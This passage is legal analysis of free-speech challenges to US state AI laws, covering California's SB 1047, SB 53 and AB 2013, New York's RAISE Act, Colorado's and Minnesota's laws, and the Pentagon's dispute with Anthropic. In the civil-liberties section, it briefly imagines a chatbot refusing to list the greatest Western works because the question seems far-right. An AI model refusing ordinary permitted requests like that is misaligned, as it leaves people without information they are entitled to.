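Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry association, called the bill a prior restraint on the creation of speech, "in this case, code". Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* cites *Reno* and *Brown* for the principle that programming language is protected. Neither case supports that very well, since *Reno* concerned what people post online and *Brown* concerned finished video games. *Bernstein*, the withdrawn encryption decision, is much more relevant.

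The objection concerned the limits on training and releasing models. In their reply of 7 June 2024, Salib and colleagues relied mainly on their argument that weights carry no human message. They added that even if a court found some expression in weights or outputs, the dangerous capabilities would almost certainly fall into a category that government may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime or speech that materially assists foreign terrorists.

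The fallback argument is weaker than the main one. Speech is usually integral to a crime when the speaker takes part in the crime, for example by offering to sell stolen goods. A developer that publishes model weights for everyone is not taking part in any particular attack, and *Holder* covered only help that people coordinated with terrorist groups.

Chamber of Progress also complained that the certification duty required developers to certify a model's safety before testing it, and to answer for whatever people later did with apps built on it. Developers would sign under penalty of perjury, which in California carries up to four years in prison. Chamber of Progress cited an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center. An attacker who speaks broken English asks a model for a professional email from the IT director of a wastewater plant, and uses it to steal passwords. Ball thought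 the developer might then face a perjury investigation, though nothing about the email looked dangerous.

The association objected that this was vague and carried harsh penalties. It could also have raised a compelled-speech objection, because the state would have made a company officer swear to a prediction she might not believe. The reply by Salib and colleagues discussed weights and outputs but not compelled statements. That omission mattered little in 2024, when the argument was about what developers could release, but it matters more for the later laws.

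Part of the certification complaint concerned an exemption that the committee removed in June. The exemption had let a developer avoid many duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The committee kept the annual certification.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute objected to the shutdown duty in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024), arguing that requiring a kill switch inherently involves the First Amendment. He had based this point on a commentary by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution. Rinehart also reported that only one of the dozen or so campaigners for the bill he had spoken to knew of the First Amendment problem, and that person had learned of it from Rinehart's own work.

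A developer could make the kill-switch argument in two ways. It could argue that the state was forcing it to write code, but that would be hard to win if judges followed *Corley*, since the state would care only about what the code did. It could also argue that the state could silence a tool that millions of people use to write. But under the June text, the developer set its own conditions for a shutdown, so having the switch would not have silenced anybody.

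A court-ordered shutdown is a more serious matter. The developer would cite *Near*, in which a judge had closed a newspaper because of what it had already printed, while the state would cite *Arcara*, in which a judge was allowed to close a bookshop because of what customers did there. *Arcara* would be the better comparison if the model had been breaking into hospital networks, but the developer would have a good argument under *Near* if the model had been giving people instructions.

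Rinehart was also concerned that the bill relied on standards of reasonableness. He quoted a blog commenter who applied a traditional formula from negligence law, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If there were a 10% chance of destroying the world economy, valued at $100 trillion, a developer would have to take any precaution costing less than $10 trillion. Rinehart called this absurd but thought it showed what happens when such ideas become law.

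If judges had applied the standard that way, the bill would have banned frontier models, but the calculation depends on one very high estimate of the risk. Judges and juries apply "reasonable care" to drug makers and airlines without demanding unlimited spending, and a developer could have asked them to do the same here.

### The August amendments and the veto

In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that replaced the perjury penalty with civil penalties, dropped the Frontier Model Division, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The final bill required an annual outside audit but no longer required an auditor's certificate before each release.

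These changes removed the threat of prison and the part of the bill most like a licence. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it kept the shutdown duty and the signed statement of compliance, which would now go to the attorney general. The objections about code and the kill switch therefore still applied. After the bill passed, Rinehart wrote that its requirements had not changed much.

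An earlier revision had also made the bill easier to defend as a regulation of conduct. The bill at first covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The legislature replaced this performance test with one based on cost, which an official can check without looking at a model's answers.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention free speech. Opponents had raised the First Amendment while lobbying him, but the veto is not evidence that the bill was unconstitutional.

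### What the later laws require

Newsom signed California's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

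New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that dropped the ban and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also imposes transparency duties.

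SB 53 neither lets officials stop a release nor forbids developers to release dangerous models. A developer that publishes a weak framework can put its model on sale the same day. It must follow that framework, but because it wrote the framework itself, it cannot easily claim that the state is imposing its own view of which answers are safe. A prior-restraint challenge to the law would therefore probably fail.

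Nearly everything in SB 53 is a duty to write something. SB 1047 contained such duties too, but if courts had struck them down, its release ban and required safeguards would have remained. If courts struck down the publication and reporting duties in SB 53, little would remain apart from its protection for whistleblowers.

### When a state can make a company speak

A law that requires a speaker to discuss a particular subject is normally content based and must satisfy strict scrutiny. If the required statement is commercial speech, the state can avoid that test and defend the law under *Central Hudson* (1980) or *Zauderer*. *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny, requires that the state have a substantial interest and that the law directly advance it and be no more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer* is less demanding, and most disclosure laws survive it.

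Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, write that judges disagree about which statements are commercial and when *Zauderer* applies. Some judges apply it to almost any factual disclosure about a product, while a minority would confine it to correcting misleading advertising.

Much of the uncertainty comes from *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled for the centres and refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice concerned services the state provided and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

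Later courts had to decide what else counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People disagreed about the danger, but the court said the rule did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. The same court has since ruled against cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a developer would cite the acrylamide and glyphosate decisions.

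Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 are more directly relevant. In one, California had required social-media companies to report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar topics. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, though it suggested that a state could require platforms to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. In the other, online businesses had to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court blocked that requirement too, because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. Those reports were confidential and went to the attorney general only on request, so a state cannot avoid the problem just by keeping safety reports private.

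The closest precedent for frontier AI laws is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026. A divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld some of California's climate-reporting duties for now and suspended the rest. The state had required companies with revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions, and companies with revenue above $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change.

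A company must still report the emissions from its own operations and from the energy it buys. According to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026), the majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they are standard facts that matter to investors, lenders and insurers. The majority thought the reporting requirement would probably pass *Central Hudson* and did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

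The panel applied strict scrutiny to the other two duties, reporting emissions by suppliers and customers and reporting climate risk, and found that both would probably fail. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that companies often have to estimate supplier and customer emissions from other people's data. The climate risk report required predictions and judgements about how the company should respond. The majority said California could instead have publicised existing reports or encouraged voluntary ones. It also saw too little evidence that compulsory risk reports would reduce emissions.

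### A safety plan under these rulings

Duty 4 of the example statute requires a developer to publish a safety plan. A court that followed *Sanchez* would probably not treat every sentence of the plan alike. Suppose the plan contained these four:

| Sentence in the plan | Closest comparison | Probable test |
|---|---|---|
| "The model completed 14 of our 200 test tasks." | Emissions from a company's own operations | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* |
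| "We do not release a model that completes 20 or more." | A platform's existing moderation policy | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* |
| "Companies that build on our model have adequate safeguards." | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Strict scrutiny |
| "Our model is unlikely to contribute to a mass-casualty attack." | A report on climate risk | Strict scrutiny |

The fourth sentence is the most useful to the public and the hardest for a state to require, because it is a prediction about a danger the state has chosen. SB 53 raises this problem directly, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk.

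California could distinguish the climate case. A safety summary looks more like commercial speech because it concerns a particular product that people buy and use, whereas the climate report concerned a company's whole business strategy. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also stronger than its interest in informing investors.

However, the alternatives the court identified in *Sanchez* would help a developer. Leading AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them, so a developer could argue that the state should publicise those frameworks instead. The state's best reply is that a company can weaken or withdraw a voluntary policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient. The state would also need evidence that compulsory summaries make accidents less likely, which is hard to collect for a law less than a year old.

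The parts of SB 53 that require developers to report test results, existing policies and past incidents would probably survive a challenge in the Ninth Circuit. The required summaries of risk assessments are at serious risk of being struck down if anyone challenges them. The same division would apply to an annual outside audit like the one in the final version of SB 1047. The audit itself is mostly an inspection of conduct, but a duty to publish the auditor's opinion of future risks would raise the same problem as the risk assessment summaries.

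### xAI v. Bonta

The test case for AI disclosure concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including the datasets' sources and approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no size threshold and covers systems released as far back as 2022.

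Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued over California's AI training data law on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compelled it to speak, was unconstitutionally vague, and took its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI requested a preliminary injunction in January and that the court heard argument on 23 February.

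Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare models on the market. xAI had argued that the law really aimed to remove certain kinds of bias from training data, which would have meant it regulated viewpoint. Bernal replied that xAI was relying on a passage from a supporter's testimony, and that the statute does not require any information about bias.

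He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he was inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but hesitated to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and said that later in the case xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits."

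That last step gave xAI a good ground for appeal. The government has to justify a restriction on speech, and the Supreme Court has said that it bears this burden at the injunction stage as well as at trial. xAI could therefore argue that any gap in the evidence on tailoring should have counted against California. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) describes a similar argument in the company's opening brief. According to the brief, the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", and the judge accepted that this was not enough but then speculated about what the state might prove later.

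In July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta responded that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" because they give consumers facts that help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

Several groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs for California:

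- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). S.T.O.P., one of the groups, compares the summaries to an ingredient label that easily passes *Zauderer*.
- The Knight First Amendment Institute argued for a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about a product reach the public. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that AB 2013 does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's own speech.
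- AI researchers and two policy groups argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) lists what secrecy might hide, such as benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the questions used to test it.

Although it is a free-speech organisation, the Knight Institute treats listeners' interest in learning about AI systems as a reason to uphold disclosure laws. The same interest usually counts against the state in disputes about AI outputs.

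A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, nine days after *Sanchez*. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on climate change and drug prices (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They also had doubts about how far California's argument went, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked its lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI), and AB 2013 remained in force.

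### What a ruling would do to the frontier laws

The panel is reviewing only the refusal of an injunction, so it could rule for California on narrow grounds, for example that xAI relied on generalities and failed to show how the law would harm it. SB 53 would then be as vulnerable to a constitutional challenge as before, and the parties would return to Bernal's court to argue over the evidence.

A ruling for California under *Zauderer* would protect the factual parts of SB 53, such as test results and incident reports. It would do less to protect predictions about catastrophic risk, because a developer could still argue that they are neither factual nor uncontroversial.

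The panel could also follow *Sanchez* closely, apply *Central Hudson* and leave the *Zauderer* question open. This seems the most likely outcome, given what the judges said at the hearing. The frontier laws would probably largely survive, but a state would have to show that each required disclosure served its purpose and went no further than necessary. Developers could keep suing over particular disclosures. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, told Transformer he worries that repeated injunction requests would make such laws pause and restart unpredictably (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

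The worst result for the states would be a holding that training data summaries are not commercial speech and that laws requiring them must pass strict scrutiny. If a state cannot require a plain description of a product's ingredients, it can hardly require a company to disclose its views on catastrophic risk, and the main duties in SB 53 would probably be struck down. Such a holding would be hard to reconcile with *Sanchez*, which a later panel of the same court normally has to follow. xAI could try to distinguish *Sanchez* by arguing that training data summaries describe other people's work, as reports on suppliers' emissions do. But a developer chooses its own training data, and a food company must list even the ingredients it bought.

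xAI might also win on trade secrets or vagueness. AB 2013 could then fall without much damage to the frontier laws, as Transformer notes. SB 53 lets developers leave trade secrets out of what they publish, which would make a similar claim about property harder.

A Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, though judges there would certainly read it. In October 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed retailers' challenge to a state law that made them tell customers when they used personal data to set a price. Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* explains that the judge applied the more permissive test because the required statement was factual and uncontroversial. The retailers appealed. New York could rely on that ruling to defend incident reports under RAISE, but a required assessment of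 future risk is less similar to a one-line price notice than an incident report is.

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 on free-speech grounds by the start of December 2026. xAI has shown it is willing to sue over state AI laws, having also challenged a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). A developer considering a suit against SB 53 has good reason to wait for the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013, since it will show which test the developer would have to argue under.

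## Other AI laws challenged on speech grounds

States have also faced free-speech challenges to laws on election deepfakes, biased decisions and fake nude images. None of these laws aims to prevent a catastrophe, but a court reviewing them has to ask the same questions it would ask about duty 3 or duty 5 of the example statute. So far, a judge has applied a First Amendment test only in the election deepfake litigation.

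### Election deepfakes in California

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign advertisement that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her. California enacted two laws on such material that September, and Kohls sued. AB 2839 barred people from distributing certain deceptive altered content about candidates and elections in the months around a vote. It allowed parody only with a label as large as the biggest text in the video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label similar content.

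Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He applied strict scrutiny because the law regulated speech based on its content, and he thought the state could rely on less restrictive remedies, such as defamation suits and other people's replies. He also noted that the required label could fill the screen. The following year he struck down both laws. According to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*, he held that one violated the First Amendment and that the other was overridden by Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Section 230 ruling therefore has little bearing on speech doctrine.

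Duty 3 also depends on content, but one of the judge's main reasons, that voters can learn a video is fake and disregard it, would not apply to a nerve-agent method, because a working recipe is dangerous no matter what anyone says in response.

### xAI v. Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race or sex. They also had to disclose how they assessed and reduced this risk. The law exempted uses of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

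xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that it would have to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's view of fairness, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains. The company asked for strict scrutiny, citing *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026)). In *303 Creative* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

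The comparison with the web designer is weak for most of what SB 24-205 covered. If a bank uses an AI system to reject a loan application, the rejection is a business decision, even if the system delivers it in words. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell* that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", because the ban burdens speech only incidentally. xAI would have had a stronger case if the law had controlled Grok's answers to questions about politics. The exemption for diversity would have helped xAI somewhat, since the company could have argued that Colorado had taken a side in a public debate.

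The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It was the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection rather than free speech, arguing that the law made companies guard against unintended discrimination while permitting deliberate discrimination in favour of diversity.

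No judge ruled on either claim before the legislature replaced the law. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It drops the duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI was involved in a decision that went against them. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)).

### xAI v. Minnesota

Minnesota's HF 1606 aims to stop fake nude images of real people by regulating the software that makes them. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and forbids companies to let users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. Software nudifies a picture if it adds an intimate part that the original did not show, and the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belonged to the person pictured. Companies can face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue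 for damages.

Three women told legislators that a man they trusted had made such images of them and of dozens of others. Legislators also received an estimate that one AI tool had produced about 3 million realistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office identifies the tool as Grok in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

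xAI sued on 27 July. It conceded that the state probably had a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nude images of others without consent, but argued that the law also punished companies for helping users create a great deal of protected speech. Gizmodo's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* describes one of its examples, an AI-generated image of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for the company, also thought the law was not narrowly tailored.

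In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state responds that xAI is supplying a tool, not speaking. It compares Grok's image editor to the DVD-unlocking program in *Corley* and argues that the law bans a feature, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. It also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because the company forbids nudification and has sued users over it.

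That last argument leaves out many of the users xAI claims to be defending. The company may oppose people who use its image editor to undress their classmates, but it wants customers who make political satire. The comparison with *Corley* also has a problem, because DeCSS unlocked a DVD regardless of the film on it, while an official has to look at the picture to know whether an image editor has broken Minnesota's law. The harm to the victim also comes from what the picture shows. A state defending duty 3 would face the same difficulty with written answers.

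Minnesota has better arguments about the images themselves. Child pornography made with real children has no First Amendment protection, and in 2020 the state's highest court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent under strict scrutiny. HF 1606 goes further than that ban because it can apply to a picture the user never shows anyone.

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He held that the company had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited nearly three months to sue, and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch.

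On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the law while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, partly because one challenger had waited too long (Moreno 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). The judges may have found xAI's speech claim strong, or been less troubled by its delay. The order is therefore weak evidence about how courts will treat laws on AI tools.

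The law had already led xAI to change Grok's image tools in Minnesota before the injunction, as eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports. xAI had warned in its complaint that users there would lose the ability to make satirical images and animate family photographs. The company had an interest in making the law look restrictive, and it chose how to comply. But a $500,000 penalty gives any company a reason to remove lawful features along with unlawful ones, which is the problem the Supreme Court identified in *Smith*.

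### California's rules for chatbots and minors

California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, became law in August 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Companies will have to take "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from, for example, encouraging minors to commit suicide, telling them the chatbot is human, or urging them to hide their use of it. Unless a parent changes the settings, a chatbot must also keep no memory of past conversations with a child and limit the child to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

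FIRE objects most strongly to the vaguest rules, which bar a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery" that is disproportionate to the context, or from claiming a "special or unique understanding" of a child based on a supposed special relationship. FIRE asks how a developer could know what counts as excessive, and argues that nobody would accept such rules for books or films.

The objection to the flattery rule is persuasive. If a chatbot calls a 15-year-old's poem brilliant, an official would have to decide how good the poem is. That makes the rule content based as well as vague, and *Brown* suggests that a court would apply strict scrutiny even though the audience is young. The words "reasonable measures" would protect a developer from liability for an occasional lapse, but they do not specify what the developer must prevent.

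Other parts of SB 1119 should be easier to defend. The ban on claiming to be human prevents a false statement about the product, and government has more power to regulate such statements. The time limits apply whatever the conversation is about, so courts are more likely to use intermediate scrutiny. FIRE replies that a one-hour limit still cuts off lawful conversation.

Courts could uphold California's suicide rule or strike it down. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, even through words, but not merely for encouraging or advising one. California could argue that it has more power to protect children from a commercial product.

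FIRE also worries that the restrictions could affect adults. Companies must either use an age signal that operating systems will collect when someone sets up an account, or apply the restrictions to everyone. If a chatbot company applied them to everyone, its adult users would face time limits that only a parent could change. No court appears to have ruled on any of these objections yet.

### Whether the results follow the kind of rule

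If speech doctrine mainly threatens laws that restrict messages, those laws should do worse in court than laws that regulate tools or require disclosure. The table includes AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging in *xAI v. Bonta*.

| Law | What it regulates | Speech test applied | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | A message: deceptive election content | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |
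| California AB 2655 | A message: similar content on platforms | None | Struck down under Section 230 |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | A tool, defined by the images it makes | None | Suspended during the appeal |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Care in high-stakes decisions, plus disclosure | None | Replaced before a ruling |
| California AB 2013 | Disclosure | *Central Hudson* | In force during the appeal |
| California SB 1119 | Messages, plus design features | None | Main duties begin in July 2027 |

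The two rulings that applied a speech test fit the expected pattern. One judge struck down the law about a message, and another left AB 2013, the disclosure law, in force. But two rulings are very few, and the second judge only refused to suspend AB 2013 early in the case. The Eighth Circuit's suspension of HF 1606 might suggest that laws on tools are also vulnerable, but the court did not explain its decision.

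The sample is also unrepresentative. xAI brought three of the suits and chose which laws to contest, so the table cannot show how often an ordinary AI law would survive a challenge. Some of the laws are hard to classify. Minnesota's law regulates a tool but defines it by the pictures it produces, and SB 1119 combines rules about particular sentences with limits on how long a child can chat.

A state defending duty 3 would have a stronger interest than California had in *Kohls*, but unlike Minnesota, it could not point to existing victims. Minnesota's case also suggests that a strong interest may not decide the outcome. xAI largely concedes the state's interest and attacks the law for covering too many harmless pictures. A developer would similarly attack a broad version of duty 3 for covering answers about rat poison.

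### Changing a law without a ruling

A lawsuit can also lead a legislature to weaken or postpone a law, and the timing in Colorado suggests that this happened there. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join two weeks later. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved both sides' request for a delay, under which the attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The replacement, which legislators introduced on 1 May and passed within eight days, removed the duty of care that xAI had challenged.

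But Colorado had been trying to rewrite the law long before xAI sued. Governor Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes, and a group he convened then spent months on a new version. By late April that group and the law's original sponsor each had a draft, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The session was due to end on 13 May and the old law would have taken effect on 30 June, so legislators had reason to hurry even without a lawsuit.

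The suit probably added pressure to finish the rewrite, but Colorado would probably have changed the law anyway. It is harder to tell whether the suit made the replacement weaker. If the governor's group had decided to drop the duty of care before 9 April, xAI's complaint can't have caused that change. The role of free-speech law is even less certain, because the federal government had attacked the statute on equal-protection grounds.

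## The civil-liberties case for strong protection

Companies that challenge state AI laws have products to protect, while free-speech organisations often take the same side because they fear that a government could interfere with what its citizens know if courts held that AI outputs had no constitutional protection. Barthold makes this case at length in his TechFreedom paper, and FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, presented a version of it to a House of Representatives subcommittee in February 2024.

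### From unprotected outputs to political control

Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. If most people put their questions to a few chatbots, a government that wants to control what they read only has to control a few companies, instead of the thousands of publishers, libraries and bookshops it used to face. Barthold compares a model under state control to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where some books vanish from the shelves and others come back with new footnotes. He thinks a government could rewrite a model faster than a library, and without anyone noticing.

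If the Supreme Court held that AI outputs were not speech, a government would usually need only a legitimate reason to restrict them, and officials can nearly always cite safety. People raise safety concerns about instructions for making nerve gas, but also about offensive jokes, disputed medical claims and political extremism. Lukianoff (2024) warned in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* that a small number of people could end up deciding for everyone else which ideas and "even questions" to permit in the name of safety. Barthold imagines a model refusing to list the ten greatest works of the Western canon because the question suggests far-right views. He cites a magazine column about a British government research paper that treated reading Hobbes or Tolkien as a possible sign of radicalisation.

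If AI output is not speech, the rule against compelled speech does not cover it, and a government that can forbid answers can also require them. In early 2024 Google's image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and Google changed it after complaints. Barthold asks readers to imagine a president ordering every model to draw such pictures, or to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. Required answers may be more dangerous than forbidden ones, since a user who gets a refusal at least knows something is missing.

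Whoever won the next election would inherit these powers. Barthold therefore makes his case separately to conservatives, who disliked Google's pictures, and to liberals, whom he asks to imagine Donald Trump deciding what chatbots may say about immigration enforcement or Gaza. Supporters of a safety law tend to assume that careful experts will enforce it, and he wants them to consider that their opponents might.

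Lukianoff also expects heavy regulation to leave AI under the control of the government or a few favoured companies. He fears that without competing models, society will accumulate official facts that nobody can trust. This is a better objection to licensing every model than to a law like SB 53, whose main duties apply only to the largest developers.

### Two federal orders

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "preventing woke AI in the federal government." He called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a "destructive" ideology and required the language models that federal agencies use to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools." Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional, because it covers only the government's models and the government may control its own speech. He would object to a similar order that covered everyone's models.

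The order is weak evidence that officials will censor private chatbots, because Trump acknowledged in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A developer might still change its model for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions, though Anthropic already offered a separate Claude for government. The order is better evidence of how officials use the word "neutral", since Trump demanded nonpartisan answers while naming one side's ideas as the dogma to avoid.

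In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. He also told the commerce secretary to identify burdensome laws, including those that make models alter "truthful outputs" or force developers to make disclosures that violate the First Amendment. He criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the Justice Department later challenged in xAI's lawsuit. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade a court.

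An order that discourages states from tampering with model outputs still requires someone to decide which outputs are truthful, and it invites federal officials to do so. Free-speech advocates might welcome the limit on states, but a later administration could use the same idea to attack a model's answers about vaccines or elections.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under a policy that limited what the military could do with them. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended both on 26 February 2026.

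The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California, along with the wider bans, and the other in Washington.

Anthropic's main free-speech claim was retaliation. As AEI's *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation* explains, a company making this claim must prove that it engaged in protected speech and that the government would not have acted against it without a retaliatory motive. The government's action must also be serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again.

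Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. In her *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), she noted that a few days before the bans, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with the company afterwards. When she first suspended the measures in March, she relied on an internal memo complaining of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press." Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* (2026) adds that the military had praised the company and given it a $200 million contract while the same restrictions were in force.

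The government's security argument was broad enough to cover any developer. Its lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that they conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. After that concession, the government's only remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company.

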